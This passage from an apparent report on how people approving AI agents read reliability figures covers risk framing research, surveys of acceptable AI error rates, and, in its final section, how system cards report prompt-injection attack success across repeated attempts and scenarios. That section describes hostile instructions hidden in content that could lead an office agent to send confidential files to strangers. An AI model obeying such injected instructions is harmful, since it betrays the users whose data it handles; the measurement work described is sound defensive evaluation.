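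More information about past results can make this worse. In an article for UNSW (2015), the psychologist Ben Newell describes an experiment in which participants, mostly university students, chose 400 times which of three imaginary villages to live in. One village was safe but paid few points. The other two paid more but had disasters, in 10% of rounds in one and 1% in the other. The rarer disasters did more damage. Participants knew these risks in advance. One group learned about disasters that hit their own home, another about those that hit any home in their village, and a third about those that hit any home in either risky village. The third group had the most information and took the most risks.

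Newell explains that people mostly learned from full reports that nothing bad happens in risky places. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries*, found a similar effect in three experiments, where repeated summaries of past outcomes made people give even less weight to rare events. The effect may also occur outside the laboratory. House sales after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California suggested that buyers became less worried as information spread about where and how often earthquakes occur.

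These findings don't contradict the flood experiments. The 26% figure was a forecast of the chance of a loss over 30 years, whereas the summaries listed what had happened so far, and usually nothing had happened.

An approver who reads about a pilot without failures is in a similar position. Suppose the office agent pays the wrong supplier in one task out of 20,000, and the office pilots it for 30 days, or 6,000 tasks. There is a 74% chance that the pilot will include no wrong payments, but the office should expect three or four in a year of normal use. By the rule of three, a pilot of this size with no failures can't rule out a rate of one in 2,000, or about 36 wrong payments a year.

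The manager who ran the pilot has watched 6,000 tasks, including payments, go through without a wrong payment, and will probably take the danger less seriously than the numbers justify. The evidence that the approver would be misled is weaker, because she has only read "no wrong payments in 6,000 tasks", whereas people in the experiments received summaries repeatedly while they were still making choices. The evidence applies better after she signs off, if she gets a monthly report showing no wrong payments and has to decide whether to keep paying a clerk to check payments.

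A forecast might help an approver stay careful. In the flood experiments, people who had read the 30-year figure were still buying more insurance than the others after 15 simulated years without a flood. But those years passed in a single sitting, and an approver may have to remember the figure through many months of clean reports.

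## Experiments comparing relative with absolute risk

The new office agent's improvement can be reported as half as many errors or as an error rate half a percentage point lower. Medical researchers have been comparing these two wordings since the 1990s, because drug makers have the same choice when a drug halves a small risk. Most participants in their studies were patients, members of the public or doctors, but one study tested people who approved spending for an organisation. They resemble people who approve AI deployments more closely than almost any other participants in framing research.

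### Health authorities deciding what to fund

Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995) sent a postal questionnaire to 182 executive and non-executive members of 13 English health authorities and similar bodies, which paid for health services in their areas. The members scored their willingness to fund a mammography programme and a rehabilitation programme for heart patients. The questionnaire presented the same research results in four ways, which would look like this for the office agent:

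| Format in the questionnaire | Office agent equivalent |
|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | 50% fewer failures |
| Absolute risk reduction | Error rate lower by 0.5 percentage points |
| Proportion of patients without the bad outcome | 99.5% of tasks succeed instead of 99% |
| Number needed to treat | One failure avoided per 200 tasks moved to the new agent |

Members scored both programmes significantly higher when they read the relative reduction than when they read the other formats. The difference was larger for mammography, which aims to prevent a rarer outcome. This is expected, because the same relative reduction corresponds to a smaller absolute reduction when the outcome is rarer.

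If the same is true of AI, the choice of format will matter more as systems become more reliable. A supplier that halves its agent's error rate every year can advertise "half the errors" each time. If the agent starts with a 1% error rate and handles 200 tasks a day, the first halving prevents one failure a day, but the fourth prevents only one every eight days.

The members had real authority, but they were scoring a posted form, not voting at a meeting, where someone could have asked how many women would die without screening. That number can't be worked out from the relative reduction alone. A member who saw only this figure and imagined a common cause of death had some reason to give the programme a high score. The higher scores may therefore be partly due to missing information.

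### Doctors

Even doctors, who read trial results as part of their work, are more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it cuts the risk of death by 50% than when told that it lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, or that 100 patients must take it to prevent one death. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, the plan for a study of how medical reviews report absolute risk, cites earlier experiments for this finding and points out that all three figures describe the same effect.

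*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take medication. Of the 132 who read that it would reduce her risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%, 90 (68%) said yes, compared with 25 (18%) of the 136 who read that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. In a second example, about a man at high risk, the shares were 86% and 16%.

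These figures are close to the office agent's, whose success rate rises from 99% to 99.5%. The gap of 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 60, is far larger than any in the experiments that described AI systems by their successes or errors. However, one question is about dying and the other about staying alive, and only the question about staying alive reveals that the woman's initial risk was 2%. A doctor who read "50%" might have assumed that nobody would offer the drug to a woman whose risk was so low.

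*Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (I.M. Matters, 2011), a news report for American physicians, summarises a randomised survey that compared more formats among doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva. A treatment seemed most beneficial when people read the relative reduction in deaths and least beneficial when they read absolute survival rates. Judgments were most accurate when people read the absolute death rates, the absolute survival rates and the relative reduction together. Only 56% of the doctors replied, but they were as easily swayed as the patients. If medical training doesn't protect doctors from this effect in their own field, experience of buying software may not protect an approver either.

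### Understanding, perceived size and persuasion

A format could persuade people because they misunderstand it, because it makes the benefit look larger, or for some other reason. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, separates these possibilities in *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), which combines 35 studies of health professionals and consumers. The table gives the average differences between formats, measured in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the format named first scored higher.

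| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

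The effect of 0.66 on persuasiveness is almost three times the effect on trust that Hunsicker and colleagues found when they described AI systems by accuracy instead of error. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if 50% of approvers would sign after reading the absolute reduction, about 75% would sign after reading the relative one. The 75% is probably too high for real approvals, because it is easier to say on a questionnaire that a figure is persuasive than to sign for a system.

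The last row shows that people thought a benefit was considerably larger when they read the absolute reduction than when they read the number needed to treat, but they were no more persuaded. This mismatch may be partly because different studies measured different outcomes. Still, it is another reason not to assume that wording that makes an improvement look bigger will also change the decision.

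Cochrane's reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate because the studies used substitutes for the outcomes that matter, had inconsistent results, or both. No study measured what people actually did. The reviewers searched the literature up to 2007 and reported that none of their studies involved policy makers, so they must have either left out the health authority study or classified its participants differently.

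More recent evidence on persuasion shows the same pattern. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies of how lay people respond to differences between health risks. In 14 of 17 results on what people intended to do, intentions were stronger after people saw a relative reduction than after they saw the two separate risks or the absolute difference between them. The other three showed no significant effect. The number needed to treat was less persuasive than more familiar formats in six of seven results. The reviewers call the evidence for both findings strong, but they found too little evidence to say whether any format affects trust in the information.

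The evidence is less clear on whether relative figures are harder to understand. Cochrane's estimate of the difference is close to zero, but its interval includes a moderate difference in either direction. *Evidence-based risk communication*, a review of 91 studies, concludes that people answer more accurately with absolute reductions. In a companion review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), Benda and colleagues judged most of the evidence on how well people identify and compare differences in risk to be weak or insufficient. An approver could therefore understand "half the errors" and still be more impressed by it than by "0.5 percentage points".

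### More than missing information

Most of these experiments don't isolate the effect of wording, because people who read only the relative reduction had less information than the others. In one experiment in Benda and colleagues' review that avoids this problem, all participants read the risks with and without a treatment, and some also read the relative reduction. Participants could have calculated the relative reduction from the two risks, but adding it still made the treatment seem more effective. An approver may likewise be more impressed by "the error rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, a 50% reduction" than by the two rates alone. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the relative figure may help a reader notice that a small-looking drop removes half of all failures.

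Graphs can have a similar effect. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that a difference looks larger in graphs that show only the people affected than in graphs that also show everyone else. A chart with one bar for the old agent's failures and another half as tall for the new agent's makes the improvement look large. If the bars also included successful tasks, they would look almost identical.

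The wording can also make a difference look smaller. In two experiments, people worried less about a drug's side effects when they read the original risk and the increase ("three more people in 100, on top of the usual ten") than when they read the two total risks ("13 in 100 instead of 10 in 100"). A supplier whose new agent makes more mistakes of some kind could use the first wording to play down the increase without leaving anything out.

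### What each format can hide

A relative reduction does not show the baseline, the risk before the improvement. Suppose two suppliers each promise to halve the errors of an agent that does 200 tasks a day. One agent's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, which prevents ten failures a day. The other's falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, which prevents one failure every ten days. An approver who pays the same price for both improvements prevents 100 times as many failures with the first.

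An absolute difference can hide a large proportional rise in a rare but serious harm. Suppose the old office agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer in one task out of 100,000, and the new agent does so in one out of 10,000. The absolute increase is only 0.009 percentage points, too small to show if the supplier rounds its percentage error rates to one decimal place. But leaks are ten times as common, and an office that runs 73,000 tasks a year should expect about seven a year instead of fewer than one. If the new agent also makes 365 fewer ordinary mistakes a year, it is better overall only if a leak does less harm than about 56 ordinary mistakes.

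Medical harms can also be reported in either format. *The HRT furore*, an article about hormone replacement therapy, discusses reports that one combined treatment raised the risk of invasive breast cancer by 26%. In absolute terms, this was eight more cases per 10,000 women per year, which implies a rise from about 31 cases to 39. A newspaper editor suggested that many women had probably taken the 26% to mean a one-in-four chance of getting breast cancer, which would overestimate the yearly risk more than sixtyfold.

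Relative figures do have an advantage, though. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* cites evidence that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones from one group of people to another. If this also held for AI, a supplier's relative figure might be more useful than an absolute one to an office whose work is harder than the test. Suppose the old agent fails on 4% of this office's tasks, compared with 1% in the test. If the new agent halves the error rate here too, it will prevent four failures a day. Someone who applied the test's half-point improvement instead would expect it to prevent only one.

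However, there is less reason to expect constant ratios with AI agents. A drug usually works similarly in most patients, but a new agent may be much better at reading invoices and slightly worse at booking meetings. Its relative error rate would then depend on the office's mix of work.

The number needed to treat usefully expresses a benefit in terms of the effort needed to get it. But people find it hard to understand, and researchers disagree about how it affects people's judgment. Cochrane's reviewers found that it makes benefits look smaller, while *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, warns that it may make them look larger.

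Changing formats within one report is worse than using any one format consistently, because it makes benefits and harms hard to compare. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* describes a study of papers published in three leading medical journals between 2004 and 2006. About a third of the papers that reported both benefits and harms used different measures for the two. A supplier could do the same by advertising "50% fewer mistakes, with only a 0.009-point increase in data leaks". The same results written as "0.5 points fewer mistakes, with ten times as many data leaks" would probably alarm an approver.

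### When the failure is frightening

People may also be less sensitive to the size of a risk when the outcome frightens them. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock. The median was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of a shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

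Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, tested whether the same happens with relative figures. They showed 85 psychology students graphs of how a risk multiplies with exposure. Some graphs were labelled as the risk of lung cancer from smoking and others as the risk of a car crash from speeding, but the data points were identical. The students rated the cancer risk higher throughout, and their ratings rose less for cancer than for crashes as the relative risk increased.

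A second experiment, with 100 students and staff, gave a similar overall result. The effect was clearest when people read one relative risk in a sentence, and it wasn't significant when they saw several in a table or graph. But the differences between formats were not significant, so this is only weak evidence that tables reduce the effect. Ratings for cancer may also have had less room to rise because they started higher on a scale with a fixed maximum.

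For the office agent, this suggests that "half as many data leaks" might impress an approver less than "half as many misfiled emails". If she finds any leak intolerable, halving the risk may barely change her opinion of the agent. The neglect could also help the supplier, because an approver who already worries about leaks might not react strongly enough to learning that they have become ten times as common.

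### From treatments to AI systems

When two agents differ only in their error rates, an approver will choose the same one whether the difference is given in relative or absolute terms. "Half the errors" and "0.5 percentage points fewer errors" both show that the new agent makes fewer errors. The format matters when the agent with fewer errors has a drawback, such as a higher price.

Suppose the new agent costs $10,000 a year more than the old one and prevents 365 failures a year. The office then pays about $27 per failure avoided, which is a poor deal if a failure takes a clerk 20 minutes to fix but a good one if it usually means a lost customer. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% instead, the same money would prevent 3,650 failures at less than $3 each. "Half the errors" describes both cases, so the medical finding that people respond too readily to relative reductions gives approvers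 good reason to worry about overpaying.

Reporting absolute reductions, the usual remedy in medicine, is harder to apply to AI deployments. A patient who takes a drug to reduce a ten-year risk from 2% to 1% has a one-in-100 chance of benefiting, and may reasonably find that unimpressive. For the office, however, an improvement of 0.5 percentage points per task means 365 fewer failures a year. Like a health authority, the approver is deciding for many cases at once, so she needs the absolute figure for the whole year.

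The number needed to treat may also look better for AI than for medicine. If 100 people must take a drug to prevent one death, 99 of them take it without benefit and may suffer side effects. Moving 200 tasks to a new agent may cost very little, and the office does that many in a day.

Approvers may also know more about the baseline than the participants in these experiments did. A manager whose clerk corrects two of the old agent's mistakes every day can tell that "half the errors" means one a day. The relative figure may then mislead her less, although the experiment in which people read both risks suggests that it would still mislead her somewhat. A manager buying her first agent has no such experience.

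## Surveys of how much error people accept from AI

An approver who sets an acceptance threshold before seeing any test results must come up with a figure herself. Researchers have asked thousands of people to do this for self-driving cars, medical software and credit scoring. Respondents often demand more of a machine than of a person, but how much more depends partly on how the researchers ask. Hardly any of the respondents were approvers themselves.

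Most of the surveys use one of three methods:

| Method | Question about the office agent |
|---|---|
| Name a maximum | At most, how many of 100 tasks may the agent get wrong? |
| Accept or reject stated rates | Would you accept an agent that fails on one task in 100? One in 200? One in 1,000? |
| Compare with a human | Must the agent make fewer mistakes than an average clerk, or than the best one? |

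Each method limits the answers people can give. Someone who answers in whole numbers out of 100 can't ask for 0.5%. People who choose from a list of rates can only answer within the range the researchers set. Asking people to compare the AI with a clerk gives no error rate until someone measures the clerk's. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a 2026 paper on accuracy requirements, adds that choosing the average or the best human as the standard is a value judgment, and so is deciding whether a system must meet that standard for every group it affects.

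### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, to judge each of a series of death rates as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to judge human-driven vehicles and the rest to judge self-driving ones. They stated the risk both as one death per so many people and as one death per so many vehicle-kilometres.

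The researchers worked out how much safer self-driving vehicles should be by comparing the two groups, without asking any respondent directly. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent explain the calculation and repeat the survey in South Korea. They calculate the share of people who find each death rate easy to accept or fully acceptable, and fit a curve relating this share to the logarithm of the rate. They then use the curve to find the rate that half the people would accept, once for human drivers and once for self-driving vehicles.

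| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly death rate that half accept from human drivers | 1 in 100,000 people | 1 in 480,000 |
| Yearly death rate that half accept from self-driving vehicles | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ratio between the two | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual yearly death rate on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

The ratios, averaged over acceptance shares from 30% to 80%, are 5.5 for South Korea and 4.7 for China. The researchers summarise this as four to five times as safe. The result in China was similar in both units.

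Insurance Journal (2018) reported this as a demand that self-driving vehicles prevent 75% to 80% of current traffic deaths. The answers don't quite support that reading, because people also said they would accept far less risk from human drivers than they actually live with. An 80% cut in South Korea's death rate would leave about one death per 59,000 people, still a higher rate than half the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers. Compared with the actual risk on their roads, half the Korean respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be 38 times as safe, and half the Chinese respondents wanted 376 times. The same answers can therefore imply a demand for a fourfold improvement or one of several hundredfold, depending on whether the baseline is the risk people said they would accept from human drivers or the risk they actually face.

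Liu, Wang and Vincent checked the lower figure with South Korean students, who imagined a taxi ride and rated how acceptable its risks were on a ten-point scale. On average, the students rated a human driver of average safety 4.6, an equally safe self-driving taxi 4.0, and a self-driving taxi five times as safe 4.6. This fits the lower figure, but the researchers didn't test a self-driving taxi two or three times as safe, which might also have matched the human driver's rating.

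### Why average safety isn't enough

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) suspected that people want a self-driving car to drive better than they do, and that they overrate their own driving. They surveyed 1,745 Americans, who used a slider to set the lowest level of safety they would accept from a self-driving ride-sharing car, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. On a similar slider, the median respondent claimed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Respondents who rated their own driving more highly also wanted the car to be safer.

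Half the respondents answered about a human driver instead of a self-driving car. At the higher safety levels, more people would ride with the human than with an equally safe car. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence makes people stricter towards AI by telling about half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly believe they drive better than average. Participants who were told this ranked themselves safer than 61% of drivers, while the others ranked themselves safer than 73%. The informed group also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore explain little of the strictness towards AI. The earlier correlation could partly reflect participants setting every slider to about the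 same position.

British respondents seem easier to satisfy. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 37% would use a self-driving vehicle as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is close to the standard in British law. The share rose to 57% for a slightly safer vehicle and about three quarters for a much safer one. A careful driver is presumably safer than an average one, so these respondents accepted a smaller improvement over a higher standard. The difference from the American results could come from the country, the year or the words "slightly safer", which may sound like more than 10%.

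People who accept a low safety standard for an AI system don't always approve of it. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) found that 61% of 4,860 British respondents chose one of the strictest answers about how safe self-driving vehicles should be, while 18% chose one of the most lenient. Of the lenient group, 76% had said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Several had called the idea stupid or pointless, and probably didn't care how safe the vehicles were because they didn't want them at all. The most enthusiastic respondents were more likely than others to demand high safety.

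### Errors in hospitals and offices

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) wrote *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* after a hospital in Copenhagen started using AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays and direct patients to treatment without immediate supervision. The AI misdiagnosed the first patient. The team had spent almost a year planning the system's introduction and had tested it locally, but had not tried to settle how many mistakes to allow until after this error.

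Researchers asked radiology staff at a morning conference what error rate they would accept from human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test, the AI had been wrong in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%. The staff's limit for humans was therefore realistic, but their limit for AI would have ruled out a system that performed about as well as people.

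This result depends heavily on the researchers' decision to exclude a 45th person, who accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. A rough reconstruction from the published figures suggests that including this person would shrink the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points and raise the p-value from .002 to about .07. The staff also included secretaries and administrators, and the researchers didn't record who gave which answer.

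A much larger survey found no consistent double standard between algorithms and human experts. For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), interviewers questioned 3,086 people in Germany. Everyone answered about credit scoring. The researchers then randomly assigned people to answer about either algorithms or human experts that judge job applicants, offenders and healthy living. People estimated that algorithms get about 20% to 30% of cases wrong but would accept only 5% to 7%. They were similarly strict with human experts. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

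The Danish staff judged humans and AI one after the other, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the car surveys also found a gap when each group judged only one of the two. People may be stricter with a machine when it could physically hurt them.

Patients with macular disease cared about how accurately their eye scans were read, but hardly about whether a human or an AI read them. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked people contacted through a British charity to rank 13 ways of having their scans read. The options varied in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), speed, whether the reader was a human or an AI, and whether the result was checked. Among the 181 people who finished, lowering the error rate from 10% to 5% raised an option's average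 score by 0.79 points, while replacing AI with a human reader raised it by 0.02. Having a second AI check the result added 2.4 points, more than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% did.

The patients had to rank the options and couldn't refuse them all. More than half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and some found the ranking too hard. Still, the result suggests people may accept a less accurate agent if someone or something checks its work.

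### Whether professionals are stricter

When asked how much error they would accept from AI, clinicians usually compare it with a colleague. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees. For AI that helps a dermatologist make a diagnosis, 52% wanted an error rate no higher than the best dermatologist's. For skin cancer screening by health workers who aren't specialists, 38% wanted this. The difference makes sense if specialists gain little from advice worse than their own judgment, while non-specialists could learn something even from an average dermatologist.

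In an earlier Australian survey, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 63% of dermatologists wanted AI that supports diagnosis to match or beat the best specialist. Dermatologists may have relaxed their standard since then, but with 97 respondents in that survey and 122 in the later one, the change could be due to chance. Standards also differed between specialties in the earlier survey. Radiologists and dermatologists were about twice as likely as eye doctors to want screening AI to beat the best specialist (22% and 21%, compared with 11%).

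None of these surveys asked professionals and the public the same question about acceptable error. The hospital staff's 6.8% is close to the German public's 5% to 7%, but the two groups were judging different tasks. Professionals seem to think about errors differently from the public. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, doctors, unlike patients, mostly explained their doubts in terms of error rates, false alarms and validation studies.

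*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identified military targets and could change their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately. This is an encouraging result for training, but someone who judges individual pieces of advice well can still set a poor error threshold for a whole system.

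No survey seems to have asked procurement staff or AI developers what error rate they would accept. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked 170 people a related question, how important accuracy is to them. Two thirds called it very or extremely important in AI tools for work, compared with one third for personal use. But the survey didn't define "accuracy", and an approver can't turn "very important" into an error rate.

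### What the question does to the answer

The options on a fixed scale can affect which answers seem reasonable. Partridge and colleagues offered five levels of performance, from "superior to the best" dermatologist down to "equivalent to the worst". Three of the five, including the middle one, were better than average. A dermatologist with no firm opinion who picked the middle option would count as wanting AI to beat the average. If the scale had run from far worse than average to far better, the same person might have chosen "average".

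The slider in the American car survey had a similar bias, since its lowest setting was average safety. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 896 people what percentage of drivers a car must outperform, which allowed answers below average. An answer of 75 now meant a car safer than three quarters of drivers, which may be a much smaller improvement than the 75% fewer accidents it meant on the first slider. The researchers suspect that many people had already read the first slider as a percentage of drivers.

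People's answers can also shift towards a number they gave earlier in the survey. Rebitschek and colleagues always asked people to estimate the actual errors before asking for the maximum they would accept, and those who gave higher estimates also accepted more errors. They may have become resigned to errors, or they may have just adjusted their previous answer. Lenskjold and colleagues always asked about humans first, so the staff may have used their answer about human colleagues as a starting point for AI.

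The denominator matters even when people choose the acceptable error rate themselves. In credit scoring, the German respondents accepted that the algorithm would wrongly flag about 6% of people who pay their debts. Of every 1,000 people, about 21 default. At the error rates respondents accepted on average, the algorithm would flag 20 of those 21, along with 58 people who would have paid, so about three quarters of the people it flags would be reliable customers. Someone who agreed to "6% of reliable customers" might well refuse "three quarters of those flagged", although both describe the same algorithm.

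People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as with the invoices the office agent hands back to a clerk. *Paper to Pixels* describes software that scores pen-and-paper tests for patients who fail to notice one side of their surroundings. Its lowest subtest accuracy was 75% when only perfect scores counted as correct, and 95% when the researchers allowed small deviations.

| Survey | What people answered | Human error rate given? | What the researchers randomised |
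|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and Xu | Accept or reject stated death rates | Yes, current road deaths | Human or self-driving vehicle |
| Shariff and colleagues | Slider from 0 to 100 | No in the first survey; an assumed lifetime risk in the second | Human or self-driving car; in a third study, also a note on overconfidence |
| Rebitschek and colleagues | Number out of 100 | No | Algorithm or expert; order of topics and error types |
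| Lenskjold and colleagues | Percentage | No | Nothing |
| Partridge and colleagues | One of five levels | No | Nothing |
| Clinton and colleagues | Ranking of 13 options | Same rates for humans and AI | Order of options |

None of these surveys randomly varied the question format (open or fixed scale), the anchors, or whether people saw a human error rate, so the effects described here are plausible but unmeasured. If the Danish staff had read that their colleagues disagree with experts on 10% to 14% of knee X-rays, they might have allowed AI more mistakes or become stricter with their colleagues.

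None of these surveys asked half the respondents for a maximum error rate and the other half for a minimum success rate. Someone who would tolerate at most five errors in 100 answers should require at least 95 correct ones, but might say 90 when asked for a minimum success rate. An organisation could test this with a one-line form that asks half its approvers one question and half the other.

### Is a stricter standard for AI a mistake?

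Suppose a clerk gets 1% of the office's tasks wrong and the new agent gets 0.5% wrong. An approver who insists that AI be five times as reliable as a human will refuse the agent, because its error rate would have to be 0.2%. The office then keeps the clerk and has 365 more failures a year than it would with the agent. This is the main argument for calling the stricter standard a bias, and it is stronger when lives are at stake. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than average drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

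The apparent double standard may partly reflect disbelief in the stated safety figures. When Liu, Wang and Vincent told people that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as an average driver, they trusted it less, and this lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risks. Some may have doubted the figure. Most answered before operators of driverless taxis had published much about their crash rates. An approver who doubts a supplier's test has good reason to demand a margin, but should be able to reduce it as evidence from actual use comes in.

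Others defend the stricter standard even when the figures are right. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more forgiving of radiologists than of AI when either missed a cancer. Most said that to err is human and that technology shouldn't make mistakes, which is an expectation more than an argument. But two pointed out that AI errors are systematic. A radiologist having a bad day misses a few cancers, while a flaw in a widely used system could affect patients everywhere. Similarly, if a hundred offices use the same agent and an update breaks it, they all lose a day's work at once and can't help each other. But a single repair fixes the agent for all hundred offices, whereas a hundred careless clerks would have to be corrected one by one.

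Scale alone is a weaker reason to require a lower error rate, because an agent that handles more tasks at the same error rate also does more useful work. The rate needs to be lower only if the harm grows faster than the benefit, for example because the one clerk who repairs the agent's mistakes can fix three a day but not ten.

Unclear liability gives approvers a more personal reason to be strict. One Australian dermatologist wanted both a highly accurate tool and "legal cover" against negligence claims. A doctor who could be sued for the software's mistakes may reasonably demand a lower error rate than the patient would. Clearer rules about who pays would address that worry more directly than a lower error rate, which would reduce the number of lawsuits but leave liability unclear.

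Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard*, argue for holding medical AI to a lower standard of accuracy than humans because it is cost-effective and fast. An office agent that saves time on every task could likewise make somewhat more mistakes than a clerk and still leave the office better off, as long as each mistake is quick to fix.

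## Reliability figures in AI developers' safety reports

People who answered those surveys had to come up with their own acceptable error rate. An approver who buys a model from a large developer can start from the rates in the model's system card, which may run to more than 200 pages. The developer decides how to word each rate, how many attempts to count and what to compare it with. Resistance to prompt injection is a good example of these choices, because developers and outside testers measure it for almost every new model. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in content that a model reads while it works. If the office agent obeyed one, it might send confidential files to a stranger, which would do far more harm than misfiling an invoice.

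### One attempt, ten or a hundred

The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, against strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results, compared here with the cumulative risk the formula predicts from the 4.7%.

| Attempts | Attacker succeeded at least once | Prediction if attempts were independent |
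|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is roughly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, probably because the model is much easier to fool in some situations than in others. Suppose it resists every attack in 37% of situations, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. An attacker would then succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other patterns could also fit, but all of them must include many situations in which a hundred attempts all fail.

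An approver therefore can't calculate the 63% from the 4.7%. If she sees only the 4.7%, she will be too pessimistic if she applies the formula, which predicts that a persistent attacker will succeed almost every time, and too optimistic if she ignores repeated attempts. The figure for a hundred attempts gives her new information, so changing her mind because of it isn't just a framing effect. How much weight it deserves depends on who might attack. A small office may see a strong attack once in a while, but criminals who target a bank can keep trying.

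Anthropic reported a more extreme case of clustering in July 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. It succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one. "0.54% of attempts" makes the model sound safer than "one scenario in 14", but an approver given the second figure also learns that the weakness is concentrated in one scenario, where extra checks might be enough.

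Counting by attempts and counting by scenarios can rank models differently. When Anthropic repeated this test in September, attackers succeeded five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and twice against the newer Claude Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore did better than Opus 5 by attempts but worse by scenarios, though there were too few successes for either ranking to be reliable.

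### Same model, new test

Anthropic has since retired the older Gray Swan test because its models were scoring close to the maximum. The replacement reports results for up to 15 attempts instead of 100, which by itself lowers the highest published figure, so an approver can't fairly compare Opus 4.5's 63% with a newer model's result.

On the new test, attackers with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic pointed out that Sol was ten times as likely to fail within 15 attempts. Sol was about 15 times as likely to fail with one attempt, and the 15-attempt results can also be stated as 98% resistance for Opus 5 and 80% for Sol. The conditions also differed somewhat, because Gray Swan tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other companies' models through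 their public services, which may have had some.

Two months later, Opus 5's failure rate had more than doubled, although nobody had reported a change in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes new results for it on a larger version of the test:

| Model and date of the card | Scenarios | Attacks | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
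| Opus 5, July | 28 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 37 | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 37 | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When both models were tested against the same attacks in September, Fable 5.1 failed about a fifth as often as Opus 5. A buyer who compared the rates in the cards published at each model's release would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 fails half as often, because Opus 5's card gives its July rate, which was measured against different attacks.

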